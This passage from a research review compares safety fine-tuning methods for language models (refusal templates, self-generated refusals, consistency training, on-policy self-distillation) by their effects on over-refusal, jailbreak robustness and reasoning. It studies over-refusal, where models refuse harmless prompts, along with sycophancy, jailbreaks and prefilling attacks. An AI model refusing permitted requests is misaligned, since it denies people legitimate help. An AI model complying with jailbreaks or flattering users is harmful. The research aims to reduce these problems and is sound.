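STAR-1, whose refusals include reasoning from a larger model, is a closer match to DirectRefusal because it uses the same number of examples and epochs. It caused less over-refusal than DirectRefusal on all seven models in the main tables. For example, Qwen3-0.6B refused 22.4% of the safe prompts with STAR-1 and 83.6% with DirectRefusal, while Qwen3-8B refused 6.8% and 37.6%. The amount of data cannot explain this gap. The two sets also contain different harmful prompts, but the difference in responses is the more obvious cause.

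However, a model can also over-refuse without a template. *Safety for Whom?* trained Qwen3-8B for four epochs on the model's own reasoned refusals to about 40,000 harmful political prompts, with no harmless prompts. Its refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts rose from 2% to 74%, about twice the rate after DirectRefusal. Because this run was also far longer than DirectRefusal's, the comparison does not show that a model's own refusals are worse than a template. But the result suggests that ThinkSafe's low over-refusal depends partly on its harmless examples.

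Lee and colleagues removed the thinking traces from ThinkSafe's refusals but kept them in the answers to harmless prompts. Average reasoning accuracy fell from 67.6% to 64.1% on R1-Distill-8B and from 77.2% to 57.8% on Qwen3-4B. The models had still written the refusals themselves, and the training data still included the harmless examples. So refusals without reasoning can weaken a model's reasoning even when they follow no template. Lee and colleagues suggest that switching between thinking and not thinking destabilises step-by-step reasoning, though they note that their test does not isolate this mechanism.

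Qwen3-4B's performance barely dropped after DirectRefusal training, which also skips the reasoning. This may be because the training was much shorter, or because training on DirectRefusal's one-line thought disturbs a model less than training on no thought.

The traces had a less consistent effect on safety. Lee and colleagues average the three harmful-response rates and XSTest over-refusal into one score, where lower is better. Without the traces, this score worsened from 29.5% to 44.4% on R1-Distill-7B and from 19.1% to 33.7% on R1-Distill-8B. On Qwen3-0.6B it improved from 29.6% to 27.0%, even though reasoning accuracy fell from 44.0% to 42.0%. Because the score is an average, it does not show how much of each change was over-refusal. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It reports that training models to reflect on a request before responding reduced false refusals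 and made the models less reliant on sensitive words.

Long and varied reasoning does not always protect a model's accuracy, though. SafeChain lowered reasoning accuracy more than DirectRefusal did on five of the six Qwen3 models. Qwen3-1.7B, for instance, fell from 64.9% to 60.9% after SafeChain but only to 64.0% after DirectRefusal. Huang and colleagues had found that DirectRefusal lowered accuracy more.

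### Changing only the refusal text

Kim and Kim provide the cleanest evidence that the template itself matters, in an experiment that varied only the refusal text. They used base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, so that earlier refusal training would not interfere. The table shows the percentage of XSTest's safe prompts that each model refused. Their grader also counts partial refusals and evasive answers as refusals, so the figures are not comparable with those of Lee and colleagues.

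| Model | Statement only | Statement, then rationale | Rationale with statement at the end | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 61 | 40 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 51 | 40 | 25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50 | 56 | 46 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69 | 63 | 39 | 35 |

Training on a refusal statement followed by a rationale raised over-refusal by 24 to 32 points compared with training on the rationale alone. When asked how to blow up a balloon, Llama trained with the statement apologised and said it could not help with anything that might cause harm, while Llama trained on rationales alone gave instructions. Moving the statement to the end lowered over-refusal by 10 to 24 points, although the words were almost the same, which means that much of the increase came from putting the refusal first.

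Kim and Kim then ran two further tests on Llama to find out whether the problem was the meaning of the opening or its repetition:

| Opening before the rationale | Safe prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| 15 different refusal statements | 45 |
| "Thank you for asking!" every time | 56 |
| The original refusal statement | 61 |

The polite phrase contains no refusal, yet it caused nearly as much over-refusal as the original statement. With 250 prompts, a difference of 5 points could easily be due to chance. This over-refusal probably arose because the phrase appeared only in the safety examples, so the model learned to produce it in response to alarming words and then continue with a warning.

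The test with 15 statements is the most direct evidence on rigidity. Varying the wording removed half of the over-refusal that the original statement had added, with no measured loss of safety, as the model still complied with only 2% of the harmful requests on each of two benchmarks. Leaving out the statement reduced over-refusal more. All these versions are still prescribed texts trained with cross-entropy, so the experiment compares more and less rigid targets but doesn't test a teacher's probabilities.

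Safety data is often repetitive. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) scored the variety of adjacent token pairs at 0.048 for safety data and 0.205 for general instruction data. In Kim and Kim's experiment, the statement also made Llama's first token more predictable on both harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound alarming, which is the loss of entropy that theory predicts for a template.

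In another experiment, Kim and Kim trained five versions of Llama, one for each of five keywords (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot). For each version, they added the refusal statement only to the roughly 51 training examples that contained its keyword. They then tested every version on 50 harmless questions per keyword. For each keyword, compliance was lowest in the version trained to refuse on that word. On the "shoot" questions, that version complied 72% of the time, compared with 88% for the model trained on rationales alone.

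The effect was sometimes less specific. Compliance on the "money" questions fell from 60% to 36% in the version that targeted them, but it also fell to 42% in each of the other four versions. Some differences were also small, such as the drop from 82% to 76% on "kill", which amounts to three questions.

Kim and Kim cut the rationales to one sentence, about as long as a refusal statement, and the models trained on them still refused far fewer harmless prompts than those trained on the statement alone, so length does not explain the difference. The same pattern held for models from 2 to 72 billion parameters and for up to 2,048 safety examples. The content of the rationales did matter. Llama refused 20% of the safe prompts when the training rationales named the specific request, and 34% when they used phrases such as "this kind of behaviour".

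Training on rationales alone may make models slightly less safe. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of harmful requests, Llama complied with 6% after training on rationales alone and 2% after training with the statement included. Mistral complied with 6% and 0%, respectively. The differences were smaller with a second automatic grader, and the two versions performed about equally on four benchmarks of jailbreaks and other difficult requests.

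The wording of the refusals had little effect on capability. Across six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and arithmetic, the three main versions of Llama averaged between 53.3% and 54.1%, and those of Mistral between 46.2% and 47.7%. This agrees with most of Lee and colleagues' results, in which DirectRefusal greatly increased over-refusal but barely affected reasoning. However, Kim and Kim did not test reasoning models, which may lose more capability.

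They also reproduced the effect without any training, by adding two example refusals to a base model's prompt. Llama refused 19% of the safe prompts when the examples gave only a rationale, and 48% when they opened with a refusal statement. For Mistral the figures were 28% and 51%. The spillover between gradients described earlier cannot explain this, because no weights changed. The models seem to copy the opening phrase when a request looks similar to one in the examples, and the rest of the reply then follows from that phrase. Fine-tuning on a template could cause over-refusal through both gradient spillover and this copying.

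### From hard refusals to safe completions

OpenAI made a related change when it trained GPT-5, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. The company had trained earlier models mainly to either comply fully or refuse outright, but it trained GPT-5 to give as much help as the safety policy allows. The model may answer a borderline request in general terms, and when it has to refuse, it explains why and offers alternatives.

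During reinforcement learning, each response receives a safety score and a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. Adding useful alternatives might raise its helpfulness score, and therefore its reward, to 0.6.

To test the method, they trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, with the same architecture and amount of safety training, and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones.

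The average helpfulness of its safe responses, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose by more than a point for malicious prompts but only slightly for benign and dual-use ones. The scale partly explains the large gain. It gives a bare refusal 1 point, a refusal with safety information 2, and one with useful alternatives 3, so a model can gain a point or more on malicious prompts just by changing how it refuses. The small gain on benign prompts is better evidence about over-refusal.

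Human reviewers also compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%. The helpfulness gap was similar between GPT-5 Thinking and the older, refusal-trained o3 (56% against 32%), but those two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

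Even in the controlled comparison, the models differed in more than the wording of their refusals. The safe-completion model had a different reward, and its fine-tuning examples included partial answers. OpenAI also revised its policy on illicit behaviour to let models give general information in some cases where they previously had to refuse.

The refusal-trained baseline probably did not use a rigid target either. OpenAI's earlier method, which it used for o3, fine-tunes a model on answers that a reasoning model wrote after reading the safety policy, then applies reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that a model can be more helpful when it has options besides refusing, but little evidence about templates. Their comparisons cover only safety-related prompts, so they do not show whether the change affected reasoning.

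## Does it matter which model wrote the target?

Kim and Kim varied the wording of refusals but used one language model to rewrite them all. Which model wrote the text may matter as much as the wording. The theory behind ThinkSafe implies that training on text the student wrote itself should change the student least, and that text from another model should change it more, even if that model is larger or better. A fair test would use ordinary fine-tuning on fixed text in every condition and vary only which model wrote the text.

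### Fresh and stale targets

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) ran such a test at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They noticed that a model often responds well to a plain prompt but badly once someone adds irrelevant text, such as a jailbreak or a mistaken opinion that the model then agrees with (sycophancy). In their main method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), they collect the model's response to the plain prompt, then fine-tune the model for one epoch, with cross-entropy, to give that response to the prompt with the added text.

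For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on "stale" responses that older models had written. They thought stale text might follow outdated rules about what to refuse and teach the habits of a less capable model. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method and picked the run with the best balance of robustness and usefulness, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the results.

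The sycophancy experiment used multiple-choice questions in which the user favours a wrong answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the stale responses. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model avoided sycophancy, and its percentage accuracy on MMLU without an added opinion.

| Model | Not sycophantic: before | Stale | Own | MMLU: before | Stale | Own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.8 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 61.6 |
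| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 70.3 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 77.3 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 64.0 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 73.0 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 79.7 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 81.4 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 66.4 | 89.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 23.9 points on MMLU after training on stale responses and 1.2 after training on its own. The stale responses even made it more sycophantic. But the other large loss was in Gemma 2 2B, which is weaker than GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that wrote the stale responses, so an outdated teacher can't fully explain the losses. The remaining three models changed by less than 2 points. MMLU is also fairly close to the training task, since both consist of multiple-choice questions.

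For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues collected 830 to 1,330 examples per model in which the model refused a harmful request but complied with a jailbroken version. The stale refusals came from each model's predecessor, Gemma 2 for Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tried activation consistency training (ACT), which has no target text and trains the model's internal activations on the jailbroken prompt to match those on the plain one.

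| Model | Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded (ClearHarm, %) | Harmless prompts answered (XSTest, %) | Harmless prompts answered (WildJailbreak, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 88.8 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| | Stale refusals | 3.9 | 83.7 | 81.9 |
| | Own refusals | 33.7 | 86.0 | 92.4 |
| | Activations | 72.4 | 89.5 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| | Stale refusals | 6.1 | 83.3 | 69.9 |
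| | Own refusals | 11.0 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| | Activations | 56.3 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| | Stale refusals | 11.2 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| | Own refusals | 2.9 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| | Activations | 52.2 | 81.4 | 95.2 |

Stale refusals caused more over-refusal than the model's own refusals on both Gemma models, but less on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tests are small (86 prompts from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak), so the 14-point gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash on WildJailbreak is about 15 prompts. Irpan and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash may not have been outdated enough for its refusals to do harm.

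Another possible explanation is that the runs differ mainly in how strongly they taught the model to refuse. On all three models, the refusals that blocked more jailbreaks also caused more over-refusal, and the same was true on a second jailbreak test. Gemma 3 27B is the best evidence that the source also matters, because its two versions were almost equally safe but differed by nearly 20 points on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts.

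The effect on general knowledge was more consistent but small. After jailbreak training, MMLU accuracy was 1.6 points lower with stale refusals than with the model's own refusals for both Gemma models, and 0.5 points lower for Flash. Flash scored about 85% with either kind of refusal. Its score before training, measured in the sycophancy experiment, was 90.3%, so if the two tests are comparable, it lost about 5 points whichever model wrote the refusals.

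Training a model on its own refusals can therefore still make it answer fewer harmless prompts. Flash answered 98.1% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts before this training and 73.1% afterwards. The training data contained no harmless requests, and Irpan and colleagues expect that adding some would fix the problem. Matching activations barely changed how often the models answered harmless prompts, apart from a drop of 8 points for Flash on XSTest, but it left more than half of the ClearHarm jailbreaks working on all three models.

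Refusals that a model writes itself can also be repetitive, so a self-generated target may be familiar to the model and still be quite rigid. Flash begins both of the BCT refusals that Irpan and colleagues print with "I am programmed to be a safe and". They suspect that training on specific tokens made its responses less varied. ACT led to more explanatory refusals, and to responses that more often played along with a role-play while withholding the dangerous information.

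In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) extended the method to other internal states and other problems, using LoRA on open-weight models. After they trained five models against jailbreaks with BCT, average accuracy on arithmetic, common sense and truthfulness fell by at most 0.6 points on any model. This is weak evidence that self-generated refusals are harmless, because the training did not reduce the average share of successful ClearHarm jailbreaks, which went from 35% to 36%. On Gemma 3 27B, the share rose from 49% to 51%, whereas Irpan and colleagues had cut it from 76.4% to 11.0% on the same model. The paper's jailbreak results also omit over-refusal.

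Another experiment by Gautam and colleagues shows more clearly that training a model on its own text can have side effects. Gemma 3 27B produces distressed responses when a user keeps rejecting its answers, so they trained it to stay calm, using its own responses to the original task, edited for tone. Its frustration score fell from 4.50 to 0.54 on a ten-point scale, but the share of successful jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. They think the model learned from this text to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a jailbreak.

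### Exchanging safety data between model families

Lee and colleagues separated the effect of the data's source from the effect of the size of the model that wrote it. They had Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B each write a safety data set with the same refusal instruction, then trained each model on the other's data. Qwen3-1.7B's average reasoning accuracy fell by 22.6 points after training on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B's data, compared with 0.5 points after training on its own.

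R1-Distill-1.5B became safer when trained on Qwen's data than when trained on its own. Its combined score for harmful responses and over-refusal improved by 14.3 points, compared with 8.0 points on its own data. But its reasoning got worse, whereas training on its own data had improved reasoning by 3.5 points. Lee and colleagues found similar results when they repeated the exchange with Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-7B. Each model reasoned worse after training on the other's data, even where safety improved a lot.

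A drop of 22.6 points would take Qwen3-1.7B to about 42%, well below the 54% that R1-Distill-1.5B scored before any safety training. So something about learning from another model's text made the student worse than either model had been, not just as weak as a weaker teacher. The refusals may account for only part of the drop, since the other model also wrote the answers to harmless prompts.

Larger teachers did not reliably help. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on data from three larger Qwen3 models, and R1-Distill-1.5B on data from the 7B and 8B models in its series. They report the gain in reasoning divided by the gain in safety, so it is hard to tell how large either change was. For Qwen3-0.6B, the ratio was negative with all three teachers and with its own data. For R1-Distill-1.5B, it was positive with the 8B teacher but higher when the student trained on its own data. The 8B model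 is a version of Llama and the 1.5B model a version of Qwen, but DeepSeek trained both on responses from R1, so a similar way of reasoning may have mattered more than belonging to the same model family.

Training on text from another model doesn't always weaken reasoning, either. Qwen3-8B averaged 78.7% after training on SafeChain and 78.6% after training on STAR-1. Both averages were above its original score and slightly above its average after training on its own data.

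### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

Experiments from 2026 on "off-model" fine-tuning (training on text from a different model) suggest why the results vary so much, although the experiments did not involve refusals. Researchers fine-tuned several students on other models' responses to Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, then tested them on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Most students kept their scores on MMLU and instruction following, but some did much worse on mathematics, especially harder problems. Removing the few mathematics questions from the training data made no difference.

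The researchers considered several explanations for why the students got worse. Qwen models got worse even after training on text from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are both stronger than they are, so the damage doesn't seem to come just from imitating weak teachers. Having to fit improbable text doesn't explain it well either. Perplexity was only weakly related to the drop in performance, and training on lists of three-digit numbers from a Llama model did much less damage than training on its chat responses, although the lists had higher perplexity. This is a problem for using perplexity to predict side effects, as Lee and colleagues do when they compare data sets, because training on high-perplexity text doesn't necessarily change how a model reasons.

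When the researchers mixed two kinds of training data and labelled each with a different mode in the system prompt, the students lost accuracy in only one mode, so the damage wasn't general noise in the weights either.

Their preferred explanation is that the student learns a style of reasoning that it uses badly. Qwen models normally lay out mathematics with headings and typeset formulas. After training on a small Llama model's chat responses, they stopped, and their reasoning got worse. Training a model on its own text seems much less likely to harm its reasoning, even when an instruction changes the tone of that text. Students trained on their own responses written in a pirate's voice lost almost no performance, except on the instruction-following test, which directly penalises pirate talk. Lee and colleagues found a similar result with refusals. Qwen3-0.6B's reasoning stayed stable with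 all four refusal instructions they tried, though two made the model less safe than the others did.

The best evidence for this explanation is how easily the loss can be reversed. The researchers took students that had become worse at mathematics and briefly trained them on everyday responses the same students had written before the off-model training. The students usually regained most of their lost accuracy, although the responses were unrelated to the benchmarks. Giving a student the first few words of its original answer also helped. Reinforcement learning worked less consistently. The results mostly held when the researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model then recovered only partly.

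A loss like this harms anyone who uses the model in that state, even though it is easy to fix. But it differs from forgetting, because the student still has most of its mathematical ability. A benchmark taken straight after training therefore makes the loss look more permanent than it is. Even so, letting a student try each problem up to 64 times narrowed the gap without closing it, so style may not explain the whole loss.

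For refusal training, the repair might also weaken the new refusals, because training a model on its old responses pulls it back towards the reference model. The off-model experiments couldn't test this because the students had no new refusals to lose. Lee and colleagues don't report trying such a repair on Qwen3-1.7B, so it is unclear how much of the 22.6-point loss was only a change of style.

The explanation also fits Gemini 2.5 Flash less well, because Flash lost 23.9 points on MMLU while the off-model students mostly kept their scores. But Flash had trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses to multiple-choice questions, the format MMLU uses, so it may have learned a worse way of answering them.

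### A model's own answers against gold answers

The cleanest comparison comes from question answering. Language models that read a long list of documents tend to miss an answer in the middle. In *Make Position Uninformative*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to find the answer among 20 documents. The target was either the data set's gold answer or the model's own answer after reading only the relevant document. The questions, documents and LoRA settings were the same for both. Both targets were rigid, since each was a single fixed text.

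Ma and colleagues then measured changes on LongBench, a collection of 16 tasks with long inputs. The table gives the two averages and some of the tasks whose scores changed most.

| Model and task | Before | Own answers | Gold answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, average | 48.96 | 47.45 | 44.54 |
| Questions about scientific papers | 44.2 | 45.7 | 29.3 |
| Code completion | 60.2 | 62.3 | 47.0 |
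| Trivia questions | 89.5 | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| Counting passages | 8.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, average | 31.40 | 31.51 | 31.81 |
| Questions needing several documents (2WikiMQA) | 16.9 | 18.9 | 29.5 |
| Meeting summaries | 21.1 | 21.7 | 14.9 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, training on gold answers disturbed unrelated behaviour about three times as much as training on the model's own answers. The gold answers were typically two words long, and the model began to write shorter answers on other tasks too. Its answers about scientific papers shrank from 7.0 words to 2.2, and its meeting summaries from 70.9 to 15.2. Training on a refusal template has a similar effect.

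On Vicuna-7B the two targets gave almost the same average, but only because gains and losses cancelled out. Training on gold answers improved results on questions that needed a short reply and worsened them on every summarisation task. Vicuna's MMLU accuracy was also the same with either target, at 49.5%, but the model kept its original answer on 90.7% of questions after training on its own answers and on only 81.3% after training on gold answers. For Qwen these shares were nearly equal, at 94.9% and 94.2%.

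The correctness of the targets mattered less than might be expected. By default, Ma and colleagues discarded the model's own answers when they were wrong. When they kept the wrong answers, about a quarter of the targets were wrong, but Vicuna's accuracy on the main task fell only from 65.3% to 64.6%. Qwen lost up to 2.7 points and still did at least as well as with gold answers.

Training on the model's own answers had side effects too. Qwen lost almost 7 points on trivia questions and nearly all of its already poor ability to count passages, where it mostly answered "1", an example from the task's instructions. It also scored 5.6 points lower on 100 new questions from the same source as the training data than when it was trained on gold answers. Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT models, also trained on their own correct responses, sometimes forgot far more.

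Ma and colleagues suggest that gold answers harmed Qwen more than Vicuna because two-word answers were further from Qwen's normal way of writing. Their evidence is that the loss at the end of training on gold answers was 0.54 for Qwen and 0.35 for Vicuna. The same fixed text may therefore disrupt one model but have only a mild effect on another.

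## Does matching a whole distribution beat imitating fixed text?

ThinkSafe and self-distillation both take their targets from the model itself. ThinkSafe trains on fixed text, while self-distillation matches all of the teacher's probabilities, so comparing the two should show whether matching the distribution has an advantage beyond that of using the model's own targets.

In theory, matching the whole distribution should have only a small advantage. At a given prefix, forward KL and cross-entropy on tokens sampled from the teacher have the same average gradient, so any improvement has to come from lower noise, different prefixes or a different divergence.

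### How OPSA works

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested this with a method they call OPSA. The student generates a response to a prompt with no extra instruction. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, receives the same prompt with an instruction in front and computes next-token probabilities at every position in the student's response. The loss is an equal mix of forward and reverse KL between teacher and student, summed over positions. The student then generates new responses, so the training text changes as the student is trained.

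For a harmful prompt, the teacher is told to give "a brief, clear refusal only", with no partial answer and no safer or educational version. For a harmless prompt, it is told that the request is safe and that it must not refuse or add safety disclaimers. The student never sees these instructions, so it has to learn to behave as if it did.

Unlike stored refusals, these rollouts can train the student to recover from a bad start. After "Sure", for example, the teacher may favour a word that changes direction, such as "but", and training moves the student towards that choice. However, in *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a refusing teacher take over unsafe responses partway through, and found that it was less likely to reach a safe ending when the existing response was longer.

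### Choosing the teacher's instruction

A teacher that still complies with harmful prompts is not useful for distillation, so Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate instructions and chose the one with the highest teacher flip rate. This rate is the share of harmful prompts for which the frozen model's response is unsafe without the instruction and safe with it.

To check whether the flip rate predicts the outcome of training, they trained three small models with a weak, a medium and a strong instruction. These runs used 96 harmful prompts and four amounts of harmless data. The table shows the average percentages for Qwen3-1.7B. WildBenign consists of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak.

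| Instruction | Flip rate | Harmful responses (HarmBench) | XSTest refused | WildBenign refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 19.0 | 41.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Medium | 58.0 | 15.9 | 3.5 | 8.8 |
| Strong | 66.3 | 9.3 | 3.9 | 19.0 |

On all three models, harmful responses fell and over-refusal rose as the flip rate increased. Fu and colleagues state that over-refusal did not rise correspondingly, but in their own averages the strong instruction led to more refusals than the weak one on both XSTest and WildBenign for every model. Selecting a teacher by flip rate alone seems to select for over-refusal too, because the measure uses only harmful prompts.

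The strong instruction also leaves the teacher very few ways to respond. A teacher told to give only a brief refusal probably puts most of its probability on a handful of openings, which would make it a fairly rigid target even though the student matches a distribution. In an extreme case, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, found that a teacher with safety rules in its prompt made an image-and-text model's answers short and overcautious. *SafeSteer* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that prompted teachers often fail to refuse consistently.

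### The safety signal in the first tokens

Fu and colleagues attribute OPSA's advantage to where the teacher and student disagree. They compared the refusing teacher's probabilities with the original model's at each position in 500 responses that the original Qwen3-0.6B had written to harmful prompts. The divergence was highest in the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was also high for particular tokens, including "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and for formatting that begins a structured answer, such as "Title". Position alone did not explain the high divergence at these tokens.

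The choice between complying and refusing therefore seems to happen mostly at the start of the response. Cross-entropy gives every token of a stored refusal the same weight, including hundreds of tokens of reasoning that may have little effect on that choice. KL produces almost no gradient where the teacher and student already agree, so training concentrates on where they differ. In the same measurements, a model trained with ThinkSafe still differed from the teacher throughout the response, while one trained with OPSA differed much less.

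That last result is weak evidence, because OPSA trains the student to reduce this divergence. A better test is a prefilling attack, which forces the response to begin with words that suggest compliance. These attacks succeeded between 0.2% and 14.3% of the time after ThinkSafe, depending on the model, and between 0% and 3.6% after OPSA, which did better on all five models. But OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models against PAIR, an attack that keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the model's answers. This fits the idea that OPSA mainly strengthens the opening of a response.

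Some of the divergence, however, is unrelated to safety. Liu and colleagues found that about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the KL divergence between a refusing teacher and its student. Within that 8%, just over half of the KL came from tokens they classified as irrelevant to safety, such as punctuation and changes of wording. So matching the whole distribution also teaches the student the style that the instruction happens to produce.

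### OPSA compared with ThinkSafe

Fu and colleagues trained five models with each method on prompts from SafeChain. They trained all the weights and kept the learning rate, batch size and maximum number of epochs the same. The reasoning score averages GSM8K, MATH500, GPQA and two coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP. All figures are percentages.

| Model | XSTest refused: ThinkSafe | OPSA | WildBenign refused: ThinkSafe | OPSA | Reasoning: before | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
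|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.07 | 5.20 | 24.44 | 7.62 | 51.72 | 44.32 | 47.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.60 | 2.93 | 7.62 | 20.79 | 71.42 | 67.78 | 72.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.33 | 1.07 | 14.92 | 11.27 | 84.04 | 83.31 | 86.58 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 0.80 | 3.87 | 26.98 | 8.73 | 61.23 | 57.61 | 60.94 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 1.33 | 0.00 | 14.60 | 8.10 | 73.00 | 71.06 | 71.76 |

On average, OPSA scored 3.04 points higher on reasoning, and its refusal rate on harmless prompts was 2.91 points lower. It also gave fewer harmful responses (12.5% compared with 17.2%). On three of the models (Qwen3-0.6B and the two R1-Distill models), it was both safer and less likely to refuse harmless prompts.

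The improvement in over-refusal comes entirely from WildBenign. On XSTest, OPSA was 0.59 points worse on average. On Qwen3-1.7B, it also refused 20.79% of WildBenign, compared with 7.62% for ThinkSafe, despite the instruction to be helpful. OPSA reduced harmful responses most on this model, from ThinkSafe's 13.8% to 3.9%, so the extra refusals may be a side effect of stronger safety training. But WildBenign results are also unstable. In the test of the three instructions, the strong instruction averaged 19.0% on this model, with a standard deviation of 17.6 points across the four amounts of harmless data.

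Models trained with ThinkSafe had about as little over-refusal on XSTest as Lee and colleagues reported, but they refused between 7.6% and 27.0% of WildBenign, compared with at most 0.5% for the original models. Training a model on its own refusals can evidently cause a good deal of over-refusal that XSTest doesn't detect.

The reasoning advantage is also uneven. OPSA's average lead was 8.7 points on HumanEval and 4.5 on GPQA, but only 1.5 on MATH500 and 0.9 on GSM8K, and it was 0.4 points behind on MBPP. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and each model answered each problem once. Training on fixed text from a larger model sometimes raised the HumanEval score too, as when Qwen3-8B went from 82.9% to 92.7% after SafeChain. Some of the HumanEval differences may therefore reflect how a model formats or finishes its code rather than how much ability it kept after safety training.

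### What OPSA changes

Fu and colleagues describe the comparison as a test of the training objective, but OPSA differs from ThinkSafe in at least three ways:

- **Loss:** the student matches the teacher's probabilities, where ThinkSafe uses cross-entropy on sampled text.
- **Trajectories:** the student trains on its current responses, where ThinkSafe stores responses from the original model.
- **Harmless prompts:** the teacher receives an instruction to be helpful, where ThinkSafe stores the model's ordinary answers.

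They report no run that changes only one of these. ThinkSafe also discards responses that fail a safety filter, which OPSA does not need. It is also unclear whether their version of ThinkSafe used OPSA's strict refusal instruction or the milder original.

The helpful instruction could matter a lot, because without it the teacher and student start out identical on harmless prompts, and training only corrects the student if it drifts. The instruction makes the teacher more compliant than the original model, so training can counteract over-refusal. It may also help explain why Qwen3-8B reasoned better after OPSA than before any safety training, since staying close to the original model would not explain that improvement.

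A second experiment on Qwen3-0.6B varied the divergence. With forward KL alone, the model gave 11.8% harmful responses and refused 10.3% of harmless prompts, averaged over the two tests, compared with 19.0% and 14.8% for ThinkSafe. Improving on ThinkSafe therefore does not require reverse KL. An equal mix of the two divergences refused fewer harmless prompts (6.4%) than forward KL alone but gave more harmful responses (15.4%). Reverse KL alone fell between these two settings on both measures.

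Lower sampling noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation for OPSA's lead over ThinkSafe. If it were the main benefit of matching probabilities, the lead should shrink as ThinkSafe gets more examples. Fu and colleagues also varied the amount of data on two models, measuring the lead with a score that combines harmful responses and over-refusal. Going from 10% of the data to all of it, the lead fell from 8.3 to 5.5 points on Qwen3-0.6B but grew from 5.5 to 8.9 on R1-Distill-1.5B.

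Training length may also differ between the methods. Each method's reasoning score comes from the epoch with the best safety score. On Qwen3-0.6B, OPSA's best epoch was the first. If ThinkSafe's came later, the ThinkSafe model had trained for longer and had more opportunity to lose reasoning ability.

### A smaller advantage in ThinkSafe's own tests

Lee and colleagues used LoRA on Qwen3-0.6B to compare plain ThinkSafe with on-policy self-distillation, GRPO with a reward for safe and correctly formatted responses, and a version of ThinkSafe that uses KL on harmless prompts. The safety score again combines harmful responses with over-refusal, so lower is better. The times for the two ThinkSafe versions include generating the data.

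| Method | Safety score | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 48.22 | 44.95 | – |
| ThinkSafe | 29.65 | 43.97 | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with KL on harmless prompts | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |

The KL version of ThinkSafe comes closest to testing distribution matching by itself. It still trains on the stored refusals with cross-entropy, but on harmless prompts it trains the student to match the original model's full probabilities at each token of responses the original model wrote. Plain ThinkSafe trains on text sampled from the same model, so the two versions differ mainly in sampling noise.

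This change raised reasoning accuracy by 1.5 points, improved the safety score by about 3, and added 24 minutes of computing. The reasoning gain fits Thinking Machines' finding that a model can get worse by training on its own samples. But the experiment covers one small model, and Lee and colleagues give no measure of variation between runs, so chance could explain some of the difference.

On-policy self-distillation also matches probabilities on harmful prompts and uses the student's current responses. It took more than ten times as long as ThinkSafe with KL, yet its reasoning accuracy was only 0.2 points higher and its safety score was 2.5 points worse. On this model, matching the distribution on harmless prompts was enough to get nearly all of the reasoning benefit.

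### Why the two papers differ

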